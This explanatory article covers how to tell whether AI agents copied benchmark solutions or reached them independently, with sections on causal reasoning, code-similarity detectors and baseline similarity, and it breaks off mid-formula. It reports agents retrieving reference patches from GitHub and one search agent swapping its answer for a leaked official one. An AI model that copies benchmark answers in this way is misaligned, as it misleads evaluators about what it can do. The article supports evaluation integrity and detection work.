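# Telling Copied AI Agent Solutions from Independently Reached Ones

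## What copying and convergence mean, and what else can make two solutions match

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Each run produces a transcript, a full record of the agent's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The transcript shows the agent's trajectory, the ordered sequence of its actions. Two agents working on the same task often produce the same program or answer. One may have copied the other's published work, both may have learned the solution from the same training data, or the task may allow few other solutions.

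Most of the evidence on such matches comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks that developers use to compare models. In the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks, each task starts from a change that the maintainers of a real software project made. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a task: an instruction, the project's code from before the change, a set of hidden tests, and a reference patch, or reference solution, which is the known correct answer. An agent passes if its changes satisfy the hidden tests. Maintainers of public projects work in the open, so the reference solution is usually on the code-hosting site GitHub, and copies of it may be in the training data of every model tested.

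The running example is a small bug fix in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few other signs. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so a username that ends in a line break passes the check. In two places, the maintainers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Other repairs would also have worked, such as keeping the pattern and adding a line of code that rejects any name with a line break in it. Suppose agent A publishes the `\Z` version, and agent B later submits `\Z` for the same task.

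The value of a match depends on how it came about. If B pasted A's line, B's pass is evidence that it can find and paste a line, but not that it can repair software. Copying also makes B's agreement worthless as a second opinion. If two agents each err independently on one task in ten, both are wrong on one task in a hundred, but if B copies A, both are wrong on one in ten.

### Four causal paths

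Four explanations can account for the match, and they differ in what lies behind the two solutions.

| Explanation | Causal path | How B comes to write `\Z` |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time copying | A's solution → B's solution | B finds A's code while working on the task and reproduces it |
| Common source | C → A's solution, and C → B's solution | Both models learned from the same tutorial on text patterns |
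| Memorisation | Published solution → training → B's solution | B's model met the Django patch in training and retains it in its weights |
| Independent convergence | Task → A's solution, and task → B's solution | Each agent works out why `$` lets the line break through |

A common source can be anything earlier that shaped both solutions, such as shared training data, a web page that both agents read, or a teacher model whose outputs developers used to train both agents' models (distillation). Memorisation is the special case in which the common source is the published solution itself. It has its own row because B's transcript shows no searching or reading, yet the solution is not B's own work. The username task is a real example. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduces the patch, including line numbers,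 from little more than the task's identifier. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, treats memorisation and run-time copying as separate risks. It checks for memorisation by comparing passing solutions with the reference patch, where wholesale recall would produce a cluster near perfect similarity, and for run-time copying by searching the agents' tool calls for online look-ups.

The task is, strictly speaking, a common cause of both solutions, so agents count as converging independently only if the task contains a problem and no solution. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests, including one that told the agent which error-handling block to change. The username task may also give away its solution. The task text, as Gemini recited it, includes the new pattern with `\Z`, and any agent that reads such a text will write `\Z`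 whether or not it has seen the patch. For the running example, we assume the agents see only the title of the issue, which describes the validator as allowing trailing newlines.

Philosophers of science have a general form of this table in Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, if two events occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. A common cause C "screens off" its effects from each other, which means that the correlation disappears once one takes C into account:

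P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

Suppose that 60% of agents with no other connection to each other write `\Z` in the username task (the figure is invented). Both agents in a pair will then write it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time because of the task alone. If pairs agree on it much more often than that, the task does not fully explain the agreement, and there is another cause, either a shared source or copying.

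Reichenbach's principle applies to correlations over many cases and doesn't justify a conclusion about a single match. In his example, the two lead actors in a theatre troupe sometimes fall ill on the same night because they share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version supposes that the food is bad on 10% of occasions and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 otherwise. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. A single match between A and B is likewise only probabilistic evidence of copying. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if copying took place than if it did not.

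### The counterfactual test

B copied A's solution if changing A's solution would have changed B's output. In the username task, if A had published the extra line of code instead of `\Z`, a B that copied would have submitted the extra line too, while a B that did not copy would still have written `\Z`.

The test works only if everything before A's solution stays as it was. Suppose both models learned `\Z` from the same tutorial. The test changes A's solution but leaves the tutorial alone, so B still writes `\Z` and the test correctly indicates no copying. It would wrongly indicate copying if we reasoned that a different solution from A meant a different tutorial, and therefore a different solution from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis excluded this kind of "backtracking" from his theory of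 causation.

We imagine A's solution changed rather than removed because removal gives the wrong answer whenever a backup would have produced the same result. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. Without the major's order, the soldiers would still advance, because the sergeant gave the same one. But they advanced on the major's order, since a different order from the major would have changed what they did, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis called this relation influence, meaning that changes to the cause bring corresponding changes to whether, when and how the effect occurs. B's own ability can be a backup in the same way. If B would have worked out `\Z` without help, deleting A's page makes no difference to the output, even when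 B in fact pasted the line.

Critics object that influence is too broad a criterion, since almost anything that precedes an event alters it slightly. The objection applies to language models, because any text a model reads may change a variable name or the wording of a comment. A usable definition of copying must therefore require more than some change in B's output. When a detail on A's page is altered, the altered detail must appear in B's code.

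Chance is a further complication. The same agent can write different code on two runs of the same task, so the comparison has to be between frequencies over many runs:

effect of A's page = P(B writes `\Z` when the page shows `\Z`) − P(B writes `\Z` when the page shows the extra line)

Researchers define memorisation by a difference of the same kind. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

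mem(x) = mean accuracy on x of models that trained on x − mean accuracy on x of models that did not

They estimated it by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Unusual texts scored as high as 0.65. Near-duplicate stock-market notices scored about 0.04, because a model that missed one copy had learned the wording from others. Similarly, if the Django fix appears on hundreds of pages, removing any single page from the training data would change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fix from published copies, so the counterfactual has to remove or alter all of them. Only the developer of a large commercial model could run that experiment, and doing so would require training the model again. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that, in general, researchers can observe how a model performs on a text after training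 on it, but must estimate how it would have performed without that training.

### Five hard examples

Suppose B opens A's page, sees `\Z`, reads up on how Python treats `$`, tries some usernames on the command line and then writes `\Z`. B may have worked out the answer this way, or it may have already chosen `\Z` and been justifying the choice. The transcript can look the same in both cases. By the counterfactual test, B copied only if a page with the extra line would have led it to write the extra line. Seeing the page doesn't show that B copied it, because agents don't use much of what they read. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching a document collection. After an agent retrieved a document that supported the correct answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the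 model. This measure misses influence that doesn't appear in the agent's text, so the agents may have used the evidence more often.

B might instead work out `\Z` unaided and open A's page only to check its answer. Its draft is then independent of A's page. The submission is harder to classify, because that depends on what B would have done if the page had disagreed. If B would have kept its own fix, it copied nothing, but if it would have switched, the page determined the outcome, as the major's order did, and the agreement between page and draft hid this. Agents do sometimes switch. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) shows a run in which a search agent from Perplexity calculated an answer to an exam question, found the question with its official answer in an online dataset, and submitted the official answer instead. It seems best to judge the draft and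 the submission separately, because a draft written before the look-up is still evidence of what the agent could do alone, including from memory, even if the submission is not independent.

If A and B both paste the maintainers' patch from GitHub, each has copied the maintainers, but neither has copied the other. B would have submitted the same code even if A had submitted something else, as long as the maintainers' patch stayed the same. A claim that B copied therefore needs to name the source. Comparing A's code with B's can't identify the source, because both are as close to the maintainers' code as they are to each other. The source hardly matters for measuring skill, since neither pass demonstrates any. It matters a good deal for an accusation against B, and also for counting agreement, because the two submissions represent only one piece of work. If B instead took the patch from a page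 where A had pasted it, changing that page would change B's submission, so B copied A directly and the maintainers indirectly.

An agent can copy an idea and still write its own code. Suppose B learns from A's page that the fault lies in how `$` treats a final line break, and then writes its own check in different words. B would have written the same program if A had expressed that diagnosis in other code, but might have repaired the wrong thing if A's page had blamed another part of the validator. B's diagnosis therefore depends on A's page, but its code does not. Most of the work in a task like this is finding the fault, and comparing the text of the two programs will not reveal that B copied the diagnosis. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing applications, counted the lines of the original source code that reappeared exactly in the agents' versions. The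 median share was below 0.1% on every platform, and the highest share was under 3.2%. *RecreationWorld* rightly concludes only that large-scale verbatim recall is unlikely to explain the scores, since these counts don't show how much of the design came from elsewhere.

In the last example, B recalls the `\Z` patch from training and then finds it online. Either source would have been enough, so removing just one changes nothing, and a removal test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. A better test is to change the page. If B reproduces the extra line from a doctored page, the page determined its output. If B still writes `\Z`, it may have memorised the patch or worked out the fix itself. *LiveBrowseComp* similarly notes that correct answers given without any tools may not be memorised. If B did memorise the patch, only the route is uncertain. B's solution depends on the maintainers'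 either way, because if they had chosen a different repair, both the page and B's memory would have contained that one.

### Seeing, using and needing

Reports of copying often conflate three claims that need different evidence. An agent saw a solution if the solution's text entered the run, which can be checked in a complete transcript. The agent used the solution if changing the solution would have led to a corresponding change in the agent's output. It needed the solution if it would have failed without it. This can be estimated by search ablation, which means running the same agent on the same tasks with and without access to the places that may hold the answer.

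*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, includes an audit with evidence on all three. The audit ran five agent configurations on tasks taken from public code repositories, once with network access and once without. Scans of the runs with network access found that four configurations had retrieved the original source code, and manual inspection found direct reuse in the traces reviewed. All four also solved more tasks with network access than without it, which is relevant to whether they needed the retrieved code.

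Models often copy from sources they don't need, judging by Dan and colleagues' results. In an earlier round of their work, a frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two thirds. A removal test would have missed the copying on all 237. The other 114 are weaker evidence that the model needed GitHub than they seem, because outcomes vary between runs and some of those tasks might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available. The 237 passes don't establish independent work either. As the researchers point out, blocking GitHub stops retrieval but doesn't stop the model from recalling solutions it has memorised, so it may still have relied on the original patch.

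Blocking material can also make an agent seem to need it more than it does. *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. The share of questions that six models answered correctly in at least one of four attempts fell to an average of 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools at all. Fruitless searching had led the models away from answers they could otherwise give, so a fall in performance after blocking does not by itself show that an agent needed the blocked material.

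## How code-similarity detectors work

Most tools for comparing programs come from universities, where teachers use them to find students who copy each other's homework. Educators mostly use two, MOSS and JPlag, according to *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging* (Sağlam, Niehues et al.). Both rank the pairs of programs in a batch by similarity, and a person then inspects the most similar pairs. The same tools can compare agent B's program with agent A's, or with a reference solution.

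### Turning code into tokens

Anyone can rename a program's variables and reword its comments without changing what it does, so detectors discard such details before comparing programs. *Towards Robust Plagiarism Detection in Programming Education* (Maisch, Hagel and Bartel, 2025) describes how JPlag and similar tools do this. Such a tool splits the code into words and symbols and parses them into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program nest inside each other. It then walks through the tree in roughly the order of the code. Each time it enters or leaves a structurally important element, such as a method or a loop, it adds a token for that type of element to a list, leaving out names, values, comments and layout.

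Here are two ways to add up a list of prices:

```
total = 0                        s = 0
for price in prices:             for x in items:
    total = total + price            s += x
```

Both pieces of code can become the same four tokens: assignment, loop start, assignment, loop end. The tool's designers decide which elements get a token and which share one. Here `=` and `+=` share a type, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the tokens. Grouping more elements under one type makes copying harder to disguise, but it also makes unrelated programs look more alike.

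For the username task, this process discards too much information. Replacing `$` with `\Z` changes only the characters inside a text value, and the token list omits values. A's repaired file therefore has the same tokens as the broken file, and so does the file of an agent that changed nothing. Only the alternative repair, which adds a line of code, would produce a different list.

Agents that repair existing software also start from the same project, so two submitted files will match almost everywhere even if neither agent copied the other. Teachers have the same problem with code they hand out to the whole class. MOSS processes the handout separately and discards every match with it. In the username task, discarding the project's own code would leave one changed line in each of two places, which is too little for any of these methods. The methods work better on programs an agent wrote from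 scratch.

### Winnowing

To avoid comparing every passage with every other in a large batch of documents, MOSS keeps a small sample of each document, called its fingerprints, and compares only those. This finds a shared passage only if both documents keep the same fingerprint from it. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way of choosing fingerprints that guarantees this for any shared passage above a chosen length. Dolos, a newer detector, uses the same algorithm.

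Their example is a song lyric, "A do run run run, a do run run". Lowercased and stripped of spaces and punctuation, it becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. The procedure is the same for code, with tokens in place of letters.

1. Take every run of k consecutive letters. With k = 5, the runs are `adoru`, `dorun`, `orunr` and so on, 17 in all.
2. Turn each run into a number, its hash, by a fixed formula, so that the same run always gives the same number. The example uses made-up hashes: 77 74 42 17 98 50 17 98 8 for the first nine runs, and 88 67 39 77 74 42 17 98 for the other eight.
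3. Slide a window of w hashes along this list and keep the smallest hash in each window. If the smallest value occurs twice in a window, keep the one further to the right.

With w = 4 there are 14 windows, but neighbouring windows often keep the same hash:

| Windows | Contents of the first one | Hash kept | Its place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 77 74 42 17 | 17 | 4th |
| 4 and 5 | 17 98 50 17 | 17 | 7th |
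| 6 to 9 | 50 17 98 8 | 8 | 9th |
| 10 to 12 | 88 67 39 77 | 39 | 12th |
| 13 and 14 | 77 74 42 17 | 17 | 16th |

The lyric ends up with five fingerprints. Another text, "They do run run home", becomes `theydorunrunhome` and shares the eight letters `dorunrun` with the lyric. In both texts these letters produce the hashes 74 42 17 98, which fill one window. The detector keeps the smallest, 17, as a fingerprint for each text, so the comparison finds the match.

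The guarantee holds because two documents that share a passage of w + k − 1 letters also share a full window of hashes. A passage of n letters contains n − k + 1 runs of length k, because the last k − 1 letters are too close to the end to start one. If n = w + k − 1, the passage contains exactly w runs, which is one window. The rule for choosing a hash depends only on the numbers in the window, so it chooses the same hash in both documents. A longer passage contains more than one such window. In the example, w + k − 1 = 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, the length of `dorunrun`.

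The detector can miss shorter matches. Suppose the second text shared only the seven letters `orunrun`, with hashes 42 17 98. Every window that includes this 17 would also include a hash from outside the shared passage. If the hashes just before and just after the passage were both below 17, the detector would keep those instead of the 17. By design, it never finds matches shorter than k letters, since common words and idioms would otherwise dominate the results.

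Simpler rules for choosing fingerprints can miss copied text. If a tool kept every tenth hash, one extra letter at the start of a document would shift all the positions, and two nearly identical documents might share no fingerprints. Earlier tools kept every hash divisible by some number p, which avoids the shift but sets no limit on the gaps between fingerprints. Schleimer and colleagues tested this rule on 500,000 web pages with p = 50 and found a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters with no fingerprints.

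The sample stays small because neighbouring windows usually share their smallest hash. Two neighbouring windows together cover w + 1 hashes. If the smallest of these is not at either end, both windows contain it and keep it, so the second window adds no fingerprint. The second window adds one only if the smallest hash is at an end, which happens by chance 2 times in w + 1. With w = 100, the predicted share of hashes kept is 1.98%, and on the web pages the tool kept 1.99%.

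MOSS stores each fingerprint with its document and line number, looks up which other documents contain it, and ranks pairs of documents by how many fingerprints they share. It also joins matches that are consecutive in both documents and shows the user the matching passages side by side.

The user still has to choose k. From informal trials on MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues report that each type of document has a sharp threshold, where matches at one value of k are probably copies but a slightly smaller value produces obvious false alarms. They also report that nobody had ever complained of a false positive, meaning a hash collision, where two different passages get the same number. A match without a collision can still have an innocent explanation. Their experience also comes from texts and homework that people wrote. Two language models trained on much the same text may independently produce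 the same long passage where two students would not, so a k that suits a classroom may be too small for agents.

### Greedy string tiling

JPlag compares the full token sequences of two programs rather than a sample. It finds the longest stretch of tokens that both programs contain, marks those tokens in both so that no later match can use them, and repeats the search on what remains until no shared stretch reaches a minimum length. The method is called greedy string tiling because each match covers part of both programs like a tile.

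Let each letter stand for a type of token, and set the minimum length to three:

- Program A: P Q R S T U V W X Y
- Program B: U V W X Z P Q R S T Z Z

The longest shared stretch is P Q R S T, with five tokens. After marking it, the tool finds U V W X, with four. Nothing else of length three or more remains, so nine tokens match. The score is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the total length of both programs:

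similarity = 2 × 9 / (10 + 12) = 82%

The factor of two counts each matched token once for each program, so identical programs score 100%. The two stretches appear in the opposite order in B, but this doesn't affect the score. Raising the minimum length to five would make the tool ignore U V W X and lower the score to 2 × 5 / 22, or 45%. A low minimum raises the scores of unrelated programs, while a high one makes the tool miss copies in which someone has broken up the shared stretches.

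Because the formula divides by the combined length of both programs, a complete copy inside a larger program can score low. If B pastes all 100 tokens of A's solution into its own program, bringing it to 900 tokens, the score is 2 × 100 / (100 + 900), or 20%. When an agent may have pasted a short solution into a large project, the share of A's tokens that reappear in B is more useful, and here it is 100%.

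### Scores for rewritten copies

Language models can now disguise a copied program, a task teachers used to assume took as much skill as writing a new one. Researchers in Karlsruhe have measured how far this lowers the similarity scores that detectors produce. They report scores rather than detection rates because detectors only rank pairs of programs by similarity, and a person then decides whether one was copied.

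Maisch, Hagel and Bartel took five student programs from each of three Java assignments and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in response to 15 different prompts. This gave them 224 usable copies. They compared each copy with its original, and also compared the students' own programs with each other. They ran JPlag in its standard form and in a tolerant form, which gives partial credit when two tokens differ but are of related types. The start of a `for` loop and the start of a `while` loop, for instance, count as two-thirds alike. The median scores were:

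| Assignment | Student pairs, standard | Copies, standard | Student pairs, tolerant | Copies, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search | 5.1% | 54.6% | 6.2% | 58.5% |
| Spanning trees | about 0% | 66.7% | about 0% | 72.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 6.1% | 28.2% | 12.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4's rewriting lowered the typical copy's similarity score far below 100%, but not to the level of two unrelated students' work. Tolerant matching helped only a little, widening the gap between copies and student pairs, which is all a detector can use, by 1 to 6 percentage points. It raised scores for both groups and doubled the median for student pairs on tic-tac-toe. The increase for student pairs was statistically significant on all three assignments, while the increase for copies was significant only on tic-tac-toe.

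A rewritten copy often still contains most of the original's tokens, but in pieces too short to reach JPlag's minimum match length. Sağlam and colleagues tried a different remedy, which joins matches before JPlag discards the short ones. Their method joins two matches if they follow each other in the same order in both programs with no other match between them, each has at least two tokens, and no more than six unmatched tokens separate them. It also removes the unmatched tokens in the gap. The method repeats this until it can join no more matches, and only then applies the minimum length.

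In their worked example, two programs of nine tokens each share three stretches, of two, three and three tokens, with a single unmatched token in each gap. With a minimum match length of four, JPlag ignores all three stretches and the score is 0%. Joining the first two gives a match of five tokens and removes one unmatched token, so the score is 2 × 5 / 17, or 58.8%. Joining the third gives 2 × 8 / 16, or 100%, even though the programs still differ, because the unmatched tokens no longer count towards the length.

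Sağlam and colleagues tested merging on 758 student programs from five assignments and 787 programs that automated tools or GPT-4 had produced. The median score of copies from the simpler automated methods rose by between 16 and 44 percentage points. For copies that GPT-4 had rewritten, it rose by only 6 to 19 points, partly because the model changed the programs in more varied ways. Pairs of unrelated student programs gained 2 or 3 points on most assignments, and about 9 on the one with the shortest programs. Merging therefore widens the gap between copies and unrelated programs, but it helps least with the kind of rewriting that agents are likely to do. GPT-4 disguised programs much better on some assignments than on others, with median scores ranging from 17% to 76%.

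People given the same job did worse. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Minds*, gave a working program for a board game to first-year students at two universities, in Karlsruhe and Stockholm, and asked them to make it unrecognisable without breaking it. The students could use any method, and 15 of the 26 who kept usable logs mentioned language models. The median similarity between the 35 resulting programs and their originals was 79% in Karlsruhe and 70% in Stockholm. The highest score between any two of ten independently written solutions was 26%. Only three of the 35 copies scored below that, and only one student produced a program that both worked fully and scored low.

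A cut-off at 26% would have caught 32 of the 35 copies, but that rate doesn't apply to agents. The students had at most a few hours, and many of them changed mainly names and comments, which JPlag ignores. The researchers also chose the game because it allows many different solutions. Ten programs give only 45 independent pairs for judging how high a score can be without copying.

### Trees, embeddings and running behaviour

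Token lists don't help much if B takes only the idea from A's page and writes its own code. Several other methods try to compare something closer to the programs' behavior.

Some detectors compare the programs' syntax trees and measure how much structure they share. Others build a graph of which statements depend on which, though comparing these graphs takes too much computation for large batches. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each program into a vector, and count two programs as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Detectors can also run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, or record how every variable changes during each run and compare the records.

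Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, tested these methods on 30 pairs of algorithms, chosen so that the code, the steps and the result did not all agree. In one pair, both programs visit every node of a tree, but one goes left first and the other right. In another, a recursive and an iterative program carry out the same sort. The table gives average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 for some of the methods.

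| Method | Similar code and result, different steps | Similar code, different steps and result | Different code, same steps and result | Different code and steps, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared short runs of tokens (BLEU) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax trees | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Outputs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
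| Records of all variables, as embeddings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Scores from different methods can't share a cut-off. The syntax-tree method gave a perfect score to two programs, one of which always moves to the nearest point and the other to the farthest. The embeddings gave 0.84 even to programs that differed in both code and steps, so an embedding score of 0.84 is not evidence of copying, though the same score from a token-based method would be unusually high.

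BehaveSim is Zhang and Lu's own method. It compares the intermediate solutions that two algorithms pass through on the way to an answer. Insertion sort and bubble sort return the same sorted list, for instance, but they pass through different half-sorted lists. BehaveSim runs both algorithms on the same problem from the same starting point and records each one's intermediate solutions in order. It then lines up the two sequences by dynamic time warping, which allows one step in one sequence to pair with several steps in the other, and finds the alignment with the smallest total distance:

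similarity = 1 − (smallest total distance) / (length of the shorter sequence)

Suppose the solutions are numbers between 0 and 10, with distances divided by 10. The sequences 0, 5, 10 and 0, 5, 5, 10 line up perfectly and score 1, because the repeated 5 adds no distance. The sequences 0, 5, 10 and 0, 8, 10 differ by 0.3 at the middle step and score 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. The full BehaveSim score averages these scores over many problems and starting points.

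The result depends on how one measures distance. Zhang and Lu used four distance measures to compare optimisation algorithms, which search step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Under the three measures based on how far apart the intermediate solutions lie, the conjugate gradient method was closer to an adaptive version of the Nelder–Mead method than to Newton-CG. Under the fourth, which compares the directions of the steps, it was closer to Newton-CG. Across eight algorithms, the three position-based measures gave similar rankings of the pairs, while the direction-based ranking was much less similar. The result also depends on how much of each sequence of solutions one uses. When Zhang and Lu dropped the second half, the average score for pairs with different code and different steps rose from 0.46 to 0.64. An investigator who tried several settings on a suspected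 copy could probably find one that made it look more suspicious, so the settings need to be chosen before anyone looks at the pair.

Zhang and Lu built BehaveSim to maintain variety among algorithms generated by a language model, not to detect copying. In one of their cases, two generated programs for the travelling salesman problem had quite different code but behaved alike, because both always went to the nearest unvisited city. One did so only because a bug had set the rest of its formula to zero. Both programs came from a search in which a model read earlier algorithms before writing new ones, so they may have had a common ancestor. But their matching behaviour is no evidence of that, because going to the nearest city is such an obvious strategy.

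BehaveSim also works only on algorithms that improve or build up a solution in steps. It can't compare two username checks, for example, because they have no intermediate solutions. On algorithms it can compare, it could help detect when B has copied A's idea but not A's code, provided the idea is unusual. Two agents that each write an ordinary bubble sort would get a score of 1.00 whether or not they had seen each other's work.

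### What a score measures

Swapping A and B in JPlag's formula doesn't change the score, and the number of fingerprints two documents share doesn't depend on their order either. A score therefore can't show which program came first or who copied whom. Determining that requires other evidence, such as publication dates or the agents' transcripts.

A similarity score also can't show why two programs match, because run-time copying, a shared tutorial, a memorised patch and independent work can all produce the same list of tokens. Maisch, Hagel and Bartel point out that the task, its description and the few language features that beginners know also make students' programs more alike, and that on a task with one standard solution even a very high score may be weak evidence of copying. Inspecting the code by hand can reveal details that the tokens leave out, such as an odd comment or a shared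 error.

A high similarity score is evidence of copying only if independently written programs rarely score as high, and students' programs are a poor guide to how often agents' programs do. Sağlam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 tic-tac-toe programs from the assignment's description alone, with no existing solution to copy. The median similarity between two of these programs was 21%, compared with 6% between two students' programs. Merging raised GPT-4's figure to 30% and left the students' almost unchanged. A cut-off based on students' programs could therefore flag many pairs of GPT-4's programs even though neither program was copied from the other.

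## How alike solutions are when nobody has copied

Two agents solving the same task will write partly similar programs even if they have never seen each other's work. Two solutions to the same task are an honest pair if neither agent copied the other, even if both agents learned from the same tutorial. Baseline similarity is the similarity to expect between the solutions in an honest pair. A score of 60% is strong evidence of copying if honest pairs usually score 5%, but almost no evidence if they usually score 55%.

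### Why honest solutions resemble each other

Agents working separately are more likely to write identical programs when the program is short, because they have fewer decisions to make. Suppose every decision has two reasonable options, and 80% of agents pick the same one. Two agents then agree on a given decision with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the decisions are independent, two programs with three decisions each will be identical 0.68³ = 31% of the time. With ten decisions the figure is 2%, and with 30 it is about one in 100,000. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an analysis by Hicks and colleagues in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions to some problems with solutions of about ten lines, without any evidence of cheating.

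Many tasks also determine part of the solution. If hidden tests call a function by a certain name, pass it two arguments and check for a particular error on bad input, every passing program must have a function with that name that accepts two arguments and produces that error. Template code supplied with the task makes solutions alike too, because every agent submits it.

Other tasks have one best-known method. For example, Tarjan's algorithm is a standard way to find the groups of points in a network that can all reach one another, and programmers usually look it up or write it from memory. Two programs that use it will share a long passage even if neither author copied from the other.

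### Standard solutions in a Purdue course

Ethan Dickey taught an introductory competitive programming course at Purdue University for seven semesters, with about 100 students in each. Each week's assignment was four short algorithmic problems on Kattis, a website that runs programs against hidden tests. By spring 2025, the staff were running MOSS on each problem to compare about 80 students' programs with one another and with roughly ten solutions from GitHub and ChatGPT.

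The largest case came that spring, when 15 students solved a problem by binary search on the answer: guessing an answer, checking whether it is too high or too low, and halving the range each time. The course didn't teach this technique until two topics later, and no other computer science course at the university taught it. MOSS flagged few of the 15, because students had taken the solution from ChatGPT and then written it out themselves. Teaching assistants noticed the odd technique when students came for help, and a search of every accepted program turned up the rest. After interviewing all 15, Dickey concluded that 11 had cheated and that four, about a quarter, had learned the technique on their own.

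MOSS also gave high scores to honest work. Two programs that used Tarjan's algorithm scored about 60%, although the students had applied it differently and written in clearly different styles. The match came from shared material that the course allowed, since students could take standard algorithms from books and websites if they linked to the source.

Standard solutions cause both errors. They raise the scores of honest pairs, so reviewers have to raise the cut-off and then miss copies with moderate scores. On the harder problems, the assistant who ran MOSS looked into every score above 30% when there was no shared algorithm, but often started at 40% or 50% when there was one. Once the course reached graph algorithms, plagiarism cases fell by at least 80%. Dickey thinks high scores for honest pairs helped to hide copies, but adds that the problems were also easier and that plagiarism tended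 to decline over the term anyway.

The instructor reviewed the flagged cases by hand and judged 80% to be plainly identical programs, 19% rewritten copies and 1% false alarms. The 1% is a share of flagged cases, so it isn't the rate at which MOSS flags honest pairs. On every problem, 80 programs make 3,160 pairs, and nearly all of them were not flagged. The judgments also came from only one instructor, with no independent record of who copied.

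### The same assignments before and after ChatGPT

Baseline similarity is easier to study when two groups do the same task under different conditions. *The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) compared two classes in an introductory Python course at a Dutch university. The 2022 class took the course in September, two months before ChatGPT was released, and the 2024 class had easy access to AI tools. Both had the same instructor and the same three assignments, which produced 1,614 usable submissions. The researchers recorded each submission's highest JPlag score against any other from the same class.

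| Assignment | Median highest score, 2022 | Median highest score, 2024 | Share with a 100% match, 2022 | Share with a 100% match, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 94.7% | 100% | 48.2% | 52.0% |
| 2 (functions, lists, files) | 100% | 43.9% | 61.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 (classes and objects) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 0% | 1.5% |

On the first assignment, about half the students had a perfect match in both years. Arithmetic exercises can be solved in few ways, so many of these matches may be honest, though a similar amount of copying each year would also produce these figures. On the second assignment, most of the 2022 class had a perfect match, but almost nobody in 2024 did. The task therefore allows many different programs, and copying between classmates is the most likely reason for the 2022 matches. Here the 2024 class provides a rough baseline for the 2022 class.

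On the third assignment, programs became more alike without becoming identical. The researchers suggest that students were converging on solutions shaped by AI. They also compared the 2024 programs with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the median similarity to the closer of the two was 64% on the first assignment, 19% on the second and 51% on the third. They left the 2022 programs out of this comparison because those students had no ChatGPT, but they needed those programs as a baseline. If the 2022 programs also score about 51% against the AI answers to the third assignment, then the 2024 figure is no evidence of AI use.

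Class size may explain part of the increase too. A student's highest score is the best of many comparisons, and the third assignment had 143 usable submissions in 2022 but 275 in 2024. If one honest pair in a thousand scored above some level, about 13% of students would have at least one such match in the smaller class and 24% in the larger one. Repeating the 2024 analysis on random samples of 143 programs would show how much class size matters. The two groups also differ because JPlag's minimum length excluded 54 of the 197 programs from 2022 and only five of the 280 from 2024. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues make no causal claim about AI tools, and their data wouldn't support one.

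### Programs that fail together

Independently written programs can also have the same weaknesses. Engineers who build safety-critical systems have studied this because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is much less reliable if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

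*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

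The programs were good. Six never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If pᵢ is the share of tests that program i failed, independence predicts the following probabilities for a single test:

P(no program fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

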